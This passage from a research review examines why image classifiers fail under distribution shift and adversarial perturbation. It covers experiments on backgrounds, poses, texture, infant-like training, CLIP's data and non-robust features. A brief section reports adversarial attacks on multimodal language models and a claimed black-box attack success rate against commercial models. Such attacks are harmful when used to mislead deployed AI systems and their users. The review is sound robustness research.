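Broad data without adversarial training may provide wider protection, but it does so slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing models, most of them without adversarial training, on a mixture of geometric patterns, image corruptions, changes of style and other visible alterations. Their fitted line is

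$$\text{failure rate in per cent} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

The failure rate here is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after an alteration. It falls from 36 to 23 per cent as the training set grows from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the full range in the study. A tenfold increase in network size was associated with a reduction of 13.4 percentage points, about four times as much as a tenfold increase in data. The two effects overlap because developers usually train larger networks on more images. None of these attacks used a model's gradients, so the results provide little evidence about small worst-case perturbations.

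### Go and language models

Tseng and colleagues found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) that Go programs with added defences were still beatable. Gaps in the training data are a weaker explanation for this result than they would be for failures on photographs. The rules of Go determine every legal position, and a program can generate as many training games as computing power allows by playing against itself.

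This is strong evidence against the idea that enough data from the right world produces robustness by itself. It doesn't entirely rule out the data explanation, because self-play mostly generates the positions that strong players reach against each other. An attacker can steer the game into positions that such players would avoid, and even an unlimited supply of self-play games may contain few of these. A defender can add them to the training data once an attack is known, but then has the same problem as the developer who trains on known patterns and meets a new colour.

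Attacks on language models take a different form, since text has no pixel values that an attacker could change by tiny amounts. Howe and colleagues studied how the robustness of language models changes with size. According to a summary by Zimmerli and colleagues, they found that larger models are more accurate on ordinary inputs but not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, more computing power currently helps the attacker more than the defender. But larger models benefit more from defensive training, so the balance might eventually shift towards the defender as models grow.

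This resembles the results on CIFAR-10, where larger networks become much more robust only when they also train on attacked images. The comparison is loose because there is no agreed limit on the strength of attacks on text, and the two fields measure success differently. In both fields, though, larger networks and more ordinary data have improved accuracy more reliably than robustness.

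## Experiments that vary the settings in which objects are shown

The data explanation, taken literally, is that networks are brittle because their training images show each thing in too few settings. Researchers have tested this by varying the places, poses, backgrounds and textures in the images they give networks. Most experiments measure failures under ordinary changes, and a few include attacks.

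### Unfamiliar places, poses and backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when an animal passes. Each trap records nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the view. They trained a network on 13,553 images from ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same locations, and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region with much the same mix of species. It misclassified 19 per cent of the animal images from familiar locations and 41 per cent of those from new ones.

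Backgrounds explain only part of this difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animals, the error rates fell to 8 per cent at familiar locations and 20 per cent at new ones. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between locations, and a crop still contains some background.

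In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of 30 familiar objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in front of a virtual camera and varied their poses. A classifier trained on ImageNet labelled 83 per cent of the images correctly when the objects had common poses. With random positions and orientations, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3 per cent. Turning an object by about ten degrees was sometimes enough to cause an error. The 3 per cent figure exaggerates the effect of orientation, because some random positions were far from the camera, which made the object look small.

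Nearly all the poses that fooled this classifier also fooled two other networks trained on the same photographs (99.9 and 99.4 per cent). This is weak evidence of a shared gap in the data, because if the other networks also fail on about 97 per cent of random poses, most of the overlap would occur by chance.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on backgrounds, using ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects covered up, reached 40 to 50 per cent accuracy on the original photographs, where guessing gives 11 per cent. They then tested ordinary networks on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 89.9 per cent correctly when the background came from the same class as the object, and 75.6 per cent when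 it came from a random class.

A random background therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points. But for 87.5 per cent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This resembles the difference between random noise and an attack in the linear argument, except that here the attacker only chooses among ordinary photographs.

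### Newer models

These results are six to eight years old, and networks have improved since. Even in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the more accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed. But researchers are still working on these problems. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model for recognising wildlife across geographical regions, and still uses Beery and colleagues' images as one of its two tests. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily as semantic distance, a measure of how unrelated two things are in meaning, increases. Its controls place cut-out objects on black, white or noise backgrounds to test what a model can recognise from the object alone.

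*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested several large models on IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 images in which a scene, such as a forest or a market, is arranged to form the shape of a familiar object. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15 per cent of the images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21 per cent and Llama 4 Scout in 12 per cent. These figures probably understate how well the models recognise the shapes. According to the paper's main text, the models were asked for the shape, but the prompt printed in the methods only asks for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so a model that answered with the scene was following the prompt. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

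### Changing backgrounds, poses and textures in training

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. Compared with a network trained on the original photographs, its accuracy was 17.3 percentage points higher on random backgrounds and 22.3 points higher on backgrounds that always came from one particular wrong class. It was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background helps identify the object. The network trained on those photographs needed the background to classify the object correctly in about 35 per cent of them.

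Only the images changed in this experiment, so it is good evidence that the data caused this failure. But the test backgrounds varied in much the same way as the training backgrounds, so it provides little evidence about protection against other changes.

Broader training data can reduce reliance on backgrounds without any pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet lost 6.0 points when the backgrounds became random, while one trained only on photographs from the nine classes lost 14.3. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested whether the larger number of images or the finer class labels explained the difference, and found no evidence for either. This left it unclear which property of the broader data developers should copy.

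Alcorn and colleagues had less success with poses. They added misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the ImageNet training data, but the resulting network did not generalize well to other objects of the same classes. They had only one object per class, however, and unusual poses of a single school bus may not be enough to teach a network how buses in general look from below. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that many more 3D objects might help, though they expect more from networks that make better use of 3D information.

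The best-known experiment of this kind concerns texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often people and networks chose each class, and calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

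Answers that matched neither class did not count. People had a shape bias of 96 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

To find out whether the network or the data caused this preference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the outlines of the object but made its texture useless for predicting the class. To check this, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's overall shape. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct class was among its top five predictions 70 per cent of the time. When they trained and tested it on the repainted images, this fell to 10 per cent.

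A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Because the network's design had not changed, Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture came from ImageNet. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the data, but the network started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet and then had 60 further rounds of training.

The gains extended to changes the network had never seen. When Geirhos and colleagues trained on ordinary and repainted images together, a standard measure of error on corrupted photographs fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Performance improved on 13 of 15 types of corruption, including noise, snow and fog. This fits the data explanation, which implies that variety in one respect also helps in others. However, the network trained only on repainted images was more sensitive to blur, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was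 60 per cent instead of 76. Training on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 77 per cent.

None of these corruptions depends on the network under test, so the improvement doesn't show that the network resists worst-case perturbations. Lu and colleagues also question what such a network learns. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images found only 14 per cent of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary one, and its internal features still grouped the images mainly by scene. It had learned to ignore texture when a whole object was present, but had not learned to recognise shapes in general.

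### Failures inside a known training distribution

When a network fails on a photograph, someone who blames the data can always say that the training set lacked something. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tried to rule this out in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by generating the data themselves. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories and drew every camera position, viewing direction and light at random from fixed ranges. The objects all had the same material and a constant background, so a network could not use either as a shortcut.

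A search program then started from a correctly classified image and made small changes to the camera or the lights, within the ranges used in training, until the network made an error. The table shows the camera results. The accuracy figures are for new views of objects seen in training.

| Network | Accuracy | Correct images with an error nearby | Average camera change, as a share of its range |
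|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.3% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.2% |

Changing the lights also caused errors on 25 to 65 per cent of the images that had been classified correctly. Madan and colleagues used another model to generate views slightly shifted from ImageNet photographs, and found similar failures, including in CLIP. These cases are less certain because nobody can check whether a generated view belongs to the training distribution.

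The rendered images do not refute the data explanation. The networks misclassified between 18 and 42 per cent of random new views, so a search should find an error quickly, and errors were hardest to find in the most accurate networks. The training set also covered its own range sparsely, with only 1,000 images of each object. A scene with one light has 21 adjustable values, and showing a single object with every combination of just two settings per value would take more than two million images.

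With broad coverage, the errors in Madan and colleagues' experiment were spread evenly over all camera positions, whereas Alcorn and colleagues' classifier succeeded mostly in a few familiar orientations. With 40 objects per category, the ResNet-18 also generalized fairly well, reaching 70 per cent accuracy on objects it had never seen. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results fit the idea that varied training views remove consistent failures at particular viewpoints and leave scattered errors.

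Madan and colleagues used a much simpler task to study larger samples. Each input is a list of $n$ random numbers. In one class every number lies between $-10$ and 10, and in the other every number lies between 20 and 40. They trained networks until accuracy on random test points was above 99 per cent, then searched for errors within the two ranges. Up to a critical amount of training data, the search found an error from nearly every starting point. Raising $n$ from 20 to 100 increased that critical amount almost a hundredfold. With $n = 500$, even 10 million training points were not enough to reach it.

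A network can classify random points almost perfectly and still fail here because random points leave most of each range empty. In 500 dimensions, the average of the numbers in an input from the first class has a standard deviation of about 0.26. Among 10 million points, probably none has an average above 1.5, although the class allows averages up to 10. If the network's decision boundary passes through the empty part, random tests will not reveal it.

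Madan and colleagues conclude that such failures arise because high-dimensional data lie close to the true boundary between classes. Their own simple task does not fit that conclusion well. The classes differ by at least 10 in every number, and a rule that compares the average with 15 classifies every point in both ranges correctly. A modest sample would be enough to suggest this rule. The networks failed to learn it because of how they were built or trained.

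Another of their experiments supports this reading. They took a network that had become robust in 20 dimensions after training on 100,000 points, and retrained it with one thing changed at a time. The search succeeded from only 8 per cent of starting points when they drew a new training set, but from 99 per cent when they drew new random initial weights. At this sample size, whether the network was brittle depended on its initial weights and hardly at all on the particular sample.

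They also added 20,000 of the errors they had found to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions, but this brought no improvement. Adding one fixed batch of errors is a much weaker remedy than adversarial training, so the result does not show that adversarial training would fail on the task.

### Training modelled on infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu and colleagues tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to filter ordinary training photographs. The filters made the images blurred and nearly grey early in training, then gradually weakened.

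The filter for contrast turned out to matter most. It splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold. At a simulated age of $t$ months, the threshold is

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}.$$

$P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how strict the filter is at birth and how quickly it relaxes. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the whole image passes. Strong patterns mostly carry an object's overall form, while weak patterns mostly carry its texture, so the early images contain shapes with little texture.

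The gradual training greatly increased reliance on shape. On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63 per cent. A mild version of the gradual training raised shape bias to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65 per cent. A stricter version raised shape bias to 83 per cent but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the strictest reached a shape bias of 90 per cent. Another strict version, trained on ImageNet, found 36 per cent of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, the most of any model compared, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to one test.

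Lu and colleagues also tested the networks on 16 kinds of image corruption. At high severity, the network with gradual training was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under faults such as heavy compression and missing pixels. The training included blur but not noise, rain or missing pixels, so the benefit extended beyond the kinds of change the network was trained on.

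The evidence on adversarial examples is much weaker. With gradual training, accuracy rose from 11 to 39 per cent under projected gradient descent and from 17 to 40 per cent under the fast gradient sign method. But the largest change allowed to any pixel in these tests was 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store and about one thirty-first of the usual 8/255. Saving the file could erase such a perturbation, yet the network with gradual training still failed on most images. The paper also reports gains against what it calls black-box attacks, but these are only random noise.

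Lu and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks, but they were only about half as accurate under one kind of heavy noise and took 4.6 times as much computing time to train. The two methods seem to protect against different things.

Both networks learned from the same photographs, and the gradual training only removed information from them, so this experiment added no new settings. When Lu and colleagues applied the same filter strengths in random order, the network relied less on shape than it did with the natural order. The result is therefore evidence that the training schedule affects brittleness, but only weak support for collecting more varied data.

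### Video and several views of one object

A video can show that different views belong to the same object, which separate photographs cannot. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined this information with a gradual schedule. They used videos that circle everyday objects, with ten frames per video, about 36 degrees apart. Their networks learned, without labels, to give similar internal descriptions to different versions of the same image. In the video condition, the networks also had to give similar descriptions to neighbouring frames, which show two views of one object. Cai and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the descriptions.

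The neighbouring-frame objective gave higher accuracy on both clean and corrupted images than an objective that only matched crops of the same frame. The extra views helped more here when the training method used the information that they belonged together. The schedule also affected the error on corrupted images (lower is better).

| Training | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Full colour throughout | 90.8 |
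| Colour to grey | 94.1 |
| Colour levels in random order | 87.3 |
| Grey to colour | 84.8 |
| Grey to colour, blurred to sharp, and neighbouring frames matched | 72.0 |

Cai and colleagues then trained networks on about 35,000 frames from a camera worn on a young child's head, and tested them on ImageNet photographs and on the child's own surroundings. The networks began with the infant-like schedule and then switched to standard training, but kept the neighbouring-frame objective. For a ResNet, the error on corrupted ImageNet photographs was 64.8, compared with 71.3 under standard training, while accuracy on uncorrupted photographs stayed at about 75 per cent. Three of the four combinations of network and training method improved on the corrupted photographs.

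The paper also claims that its networks rely more on shape, but its results are mixed. The same ResNet's shape bias rose only from 41 to 45 per cent, and its accuracy on black silhouettes fell from 54 to 41 per cent. Another combination's accuracy on silhouettes rose from 51 to 62 per cent. These tests used three classes, so random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and small differences are weak evidence.

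Cai and colleagues' ten test sets include no adversarial perturbations, so the gains are known only for ordinary changes. Their networks also learned passively from recordings in which the child chose where to look and what to pick up. The networks could not influence the next frame, so the experiment did not test Bengio's proposal that systems should learn by acting in their environment.

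## Comparisons of models trained on web-scale data

Most of the networks in those experiments learned from fewer than two million images. Developers now train vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web, which show far more settings than anyone could stage. Training such a model is expensive, so researchers mostly compare existing ones.

Comparing models trained on web-scale data gives weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the amount of data, the size of the network and the training objective usually vary together. Researchers can adjust for the number of images or the size of the network, but it is much harder to adjust for how carefully the images were selected.

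### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

More accurate models tend to do better on unfamiliar images, so a comparison has to separate robustness from accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One test set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Among 78 models with standard ImageNet training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

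Taori and colleagues used those 78 models as a baseline. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy under distribution shift that one would expect from a standard model with clean accuracy $x$. They fitted a straight line after converting both accuracies to log odds:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b.$$

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy under shift beyond this baseline,

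$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under shift. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. A standard model with 75 per cent clean accuracy would therefore score about 63 per cent there. If another model scores 75 and 69 per cent, its effective robustness is 6 points. People do about equally well on both test sets, so a model could in principle gain all 12.

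A model can also score well on this measure without any real improvement. If half of the standard model's answers are replaced with random guesses among the 1,000 classes, its accuracy falls to about 37.5 per cent without the shift and 31.5 per cent under it. If $a$ is 1, the baseline for a model with 37.5 per cent accuracy is 25.4 per cent under shift, so the degraded model also has an effective robustness of about 6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculated relative robustness, which is how much a change in training raises or lowers accuracy under shift. A useful change has to improve both measures.

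Few of the methods available in 2020 improved both effective and relative robustness. For example, Taori and colleagues showed models several nearly identical video frames and scored them on the frame they handled worst. On one such test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of $-8.5$ points, meaning they gave fewer correct answers than models with ordinary training.

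More data helped a little, but not reliably. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a network whose training included 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of $-0.23$ points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, from half to one thirty-second of its size. Networks trained on the larger subsets were more accurate, but their effective robustness was no higher.

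### CLIP under distribution shift

CLIP produced much larger gains a year later. Its developers at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with text from the web. One part of the model turns each image into a list of numbers $u$, and another part turns each text into a list $v$ of the same length. In training, the model has to pick out an image's own text from 32,768 randomly chosen ones. For image $i$ the loss is

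$$-\ln\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j/t}},$$

where the sum runs over all the texts and $t$ controls how strongly the loss depends on small differences in similarity. This is a contrastive objective, because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the one that matches best. CLIP can therefore take the ImageNet test without training on any ImageNet labels, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

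In this setting, CLIP was as accurate on ImageNet as the original ResNet-50. OpenAI's *CLIP* reports that the model narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75 per cent. Fang and colleagues report a drop in accuracy of 6 points on ImageNetV2, instead of the usual 12.

OpenAI suspected that other models rely on quirks of ImageNet that don't carry over to other images. To test this, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, fitted a simple classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly, which supports the suspicion. Fitting the classifier lowered CLIP's effective robustness mainly by raising its clean accuracy, so part of the zero-shot advantage comes from not being fitted to ImageNet. The rest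 is a real gain, since CLIP did better on shifted images than a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy.

CLIP still generalized poorly to images that its training data did not cover. Its zero-shot accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits was 88 per cent, compared with 99.75 per cent for people. Digits are far easier to classify than most photographs, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the gap.

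### The source of CLIP's gains

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions, its contrastive objective and its use of sentences at test time. Fang and colleagues varied these separately, so their work is much closer to a controlled experiment than a comparison of finished models is.

To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network to match the photographs with this text and another, with the same design for processing images, to predict their class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness on most of the shifted test sets, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the text-matching network with the trained text-processing half of CLIP raised its accuracy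 but not its effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then kept a varied collection of images but removed most of the language. The collection, YFCC-15M, contains 14.8 million captioned photographs from Flickr. They first trained a network on the photographs alone, by having it match altered copies of the same image, and then trained it to classify 1.7 million photographs that they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. This network reached 35.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 per cent under shift. CLIP training on the full collection gave 37.9 and 19.9 per cent.

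The other candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness also had little support. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred tests of different wordings for the class sentences, any increase in effective robustness was no larger than random guessing would produce at the same loss of accuracy. The number of images also seemed unimportant, given the earlier result with subsets of ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions help indirectly, since they let developers use varied images without paying anyone to label them.

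This is good evidence that failures under distribution shift come from the training data, but the networks in the main experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, which scored about 76 per cent on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this limitation and still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The experiments also don't identify which property of the web images matters. The images could teach a model to recognise objects in new settings, or they could include images like those in the tests.

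In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for near-duplicates of test images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, whereas the ImageNet training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04 per cent. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69 per cent of the duplicated drawings, but only 35 per cent of those with no close counterpart.

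Duplicated drawings might be easier for other reasons, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP on a filtered version of LAION. For each test image, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches explain only part of CLIP's performance.

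Deleting the closest matches can still leave many drawings of other things in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which CLIP was trained only on natural photographs. Its accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions was consistently and significantly lower than when it was trained on equally large collections containing roughly 8 to 14 per cent renditions. Replacing 13 or 16 million photographs with renditions hardly affected accuracy on photographs.

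CLIP apparently needs training images of the same general kind as a test image to do well on it, but not near-copies. This benefit is narrower than the data explanation predicts, because varied data should also help in settings that the data do not show. It is still useful in practice, since a web collection covers a great many settings.

### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

The 36-model comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues covers a wider range of training data. They altered ImageNet photographs by changing the colours and brightness, laying half-transparent circles or polygons over them, moving cut-out objects onto artificial backgrounds, and adding corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They also used ImageNet-R, a separate set of artistic renditions. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong, in per cent, for five of the models. (For corruptions and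 renditions the shares are estimates from overall accuracy.)

| | ResNet-50 | Swin V2 | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.2 million | 14 million | 400 million | 22 billion | 142 million |
| Parameters | 26 million | 198 million | 428 million | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Colour and brightness | 7.4 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Circles | 80.4 | 9.5 | 51.9 | 35.9 | 13.4 |
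| Polygons | 81.9 | 17.0 | 38.9 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| Artificial backgrounds | 19.7 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 10.7 |
| Corruptions | 39.3 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| Renditions | 56.5 | 29.7 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 17.9 |
| Average | 47.5 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 15.6 | 10.3 |

ResNet-50 and Swin V2 learned from class labels, SigLIP 2 from images and text, like CLIP, and DINOv2 from images alone. DINOv2 had the lowest average failure rate of all 36 models, although SigLIP 2 had about 155 times as many training images. DINOv2's developers had selected its images carefully, and Zimmerli and colleagues take its success as evidence that quality can matter more than quantity. But DINOv2 also has its own training objective, and its smallest version failed on 32.6 per cent despite being trained on the same images, so careful selection is not sufficient for a low failure rate.

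The separate trends for data and network size, 3.2 and 13.4 points per tenfold increase, partly count the same improvement twice, because the two quantities have a correlation of 0.59. A joint fit gives

$$\text{failure rate in per cent} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N,$$

where $D$ is the number of training images and $N$ the number of parameters. At a fixed network size, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would then lower the failure rate by only 2 points. The formula that uses data alone gives 13.

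The joint fit probably understates the value of data. Two CLIP networks of the same design, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion similarly selected images, had failure rates of 27.1 and 24.3 per cent, a fall of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. For BEiTv2, another image model, adding the larger ImageNet-21k collection to its fine-tuning lowered the rate from 25.4 to 20.1 per cent, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. The joint fit has no term for image quality, and the largest collections are mostly unselected web images. At the same number of images, models trained on web collections had failure rates almost 7 points higher than the others, and this difference hides some of the benefit of quantity.

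The effect of network size is better supported. Between the smallest and largest versions of DINOv2, which share their training images, the failure rate falls by about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. PaliGemma, which processes both images and text, is one exception. It had the most parameters and the most training images in the study, but its failure rate was 32 per cent, compared with the roughly 14 per cent predicted by the joint formula. Zimmerli and colleagues had trained only a simple classifier on top of its features, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They report no error bars or significance tests for any of these figures.

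Results also differed by type of alteration, which the averages don't show. CLIP and SigLIP 2 did better than DINOv2 on renditions but worse on every other alteration. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections contain many artistic images but little simulated noise or blur. CLIP even failed slightly more often than the ResNet-50 when objects appeared on artificial backgrounds, which are also rare on the web. Broad data help most with the kinds of image they include, which agrees with the retraining experiments.

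Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort images into ten classes. With a polygon pattern over the images at half opacity, the people scored 93.3 per cent, a mid-sized DINOv2 86.5, a CLIP model 69.1 and an ordinary ResNet-50 26.2. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on a different polygon pattern in the same colours scored 87.2 per cent, so for this one alteration, a little targeted training was about as effective as DINOv2's training on 142 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues state that people were more robust at every opacity, but the fine-tuned network scored slightly higher than people at the two lower opacities. Each person saw only 25 images per opacity, so differences of a point or two mean little.

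### Attacks aimed at a particular model

Zimmerli and colleagues did not optimise any of their alterations against the model being tested, so a low failure rate on circles, fog or paintings is poor evidence that a model would resist gradient attacks.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to adversarial attacks or synthetic changes. It attributed CLIP's robustness to natural shifts at least partly to overlap between training and test data. The weakness to adversarial attacks carries over to newer systems, because many language models that accept images use CLIP or a similar network to process them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) attacked such models with a budget of 8/255. Models built on the original CLIP were severely vulnerable, and versions of CLIP that other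 researchers had made more robust offered only limited protection.

Malik found that strong robustness depended critically on adversarial pretraining on large collections of images and text, and that scaling up image-only training was not enough. This matches the CIFAR-10 experiments, where additional images helped much more once the network also trained against attacks.

Attackers may not need access to a model's gradients. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) cites a paper by other researchers that claims, in its title, a success rate above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 without access to their internals. The figure depends on what counts as success, and these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The results under ordinary changes are also weak evidence about those models,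 since even SigLIP 2 dates from 2025.

Robustness to shift and robustness to attacks also varied almost independently among the models that Taori and colleagues tested. With the standard models excluded, the correlation between robustness to gradient attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was $-0.05$. A model can still have both kinds of robustness for some shifts. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on artistic renditions, and its accuracy on them was 5.7 points higher than without that training.

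Broad data have therefore reduced failures under ordinary changes to images, mainly where the training images include something similar. There is no comparable evidence that broad data protect models against small worst-case perturbations unless developers also train the models against attacks.

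## Experiments on what trained networks respond to

Broad data have done little against attacks, possibly because networks learn to rely on non-robust features. Researchers have tested this explanation by rebuilding training sets to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. Others have examined how networks store features and which inputs they confidently assign to a class.

### Two rebuilt training sets

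Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. They scale each feature to have an average of zero and a variance of 1. For two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

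$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Non-robust features meet the first condition but not the second.

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network and took $g(x)$, the values in its last layer before the output, as the list of features it uses. For each training image $x$ they made a replacement $x_r$. They started from a different training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise

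$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The replacement then received the label of $x$. Any pattern that the robust network ignores is left over from the random starting image, so that pattern should no longer predict the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary, non-robust network. They then trained new networks on each set without attacks and tested them on the original test images. The budgets in the table are straight-line distances.

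| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images therefore made ordinary training produce a partly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is a property of the dataset, not of a particular training method. But they needed an adversarially trained network to make the images, so the new network may have benefited indirectly from adversarial training. It also kept less than a third of the original's robust accuracy at the larger budget.

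The second experiment tested whether a network can learn the classes from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a wrong class for it, and attacked the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. The change was at most 0.5 in straight-line distance, too small for people to notice. They then labelled the image with the wrong class, so every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person (a dog labelled "cat", for example).

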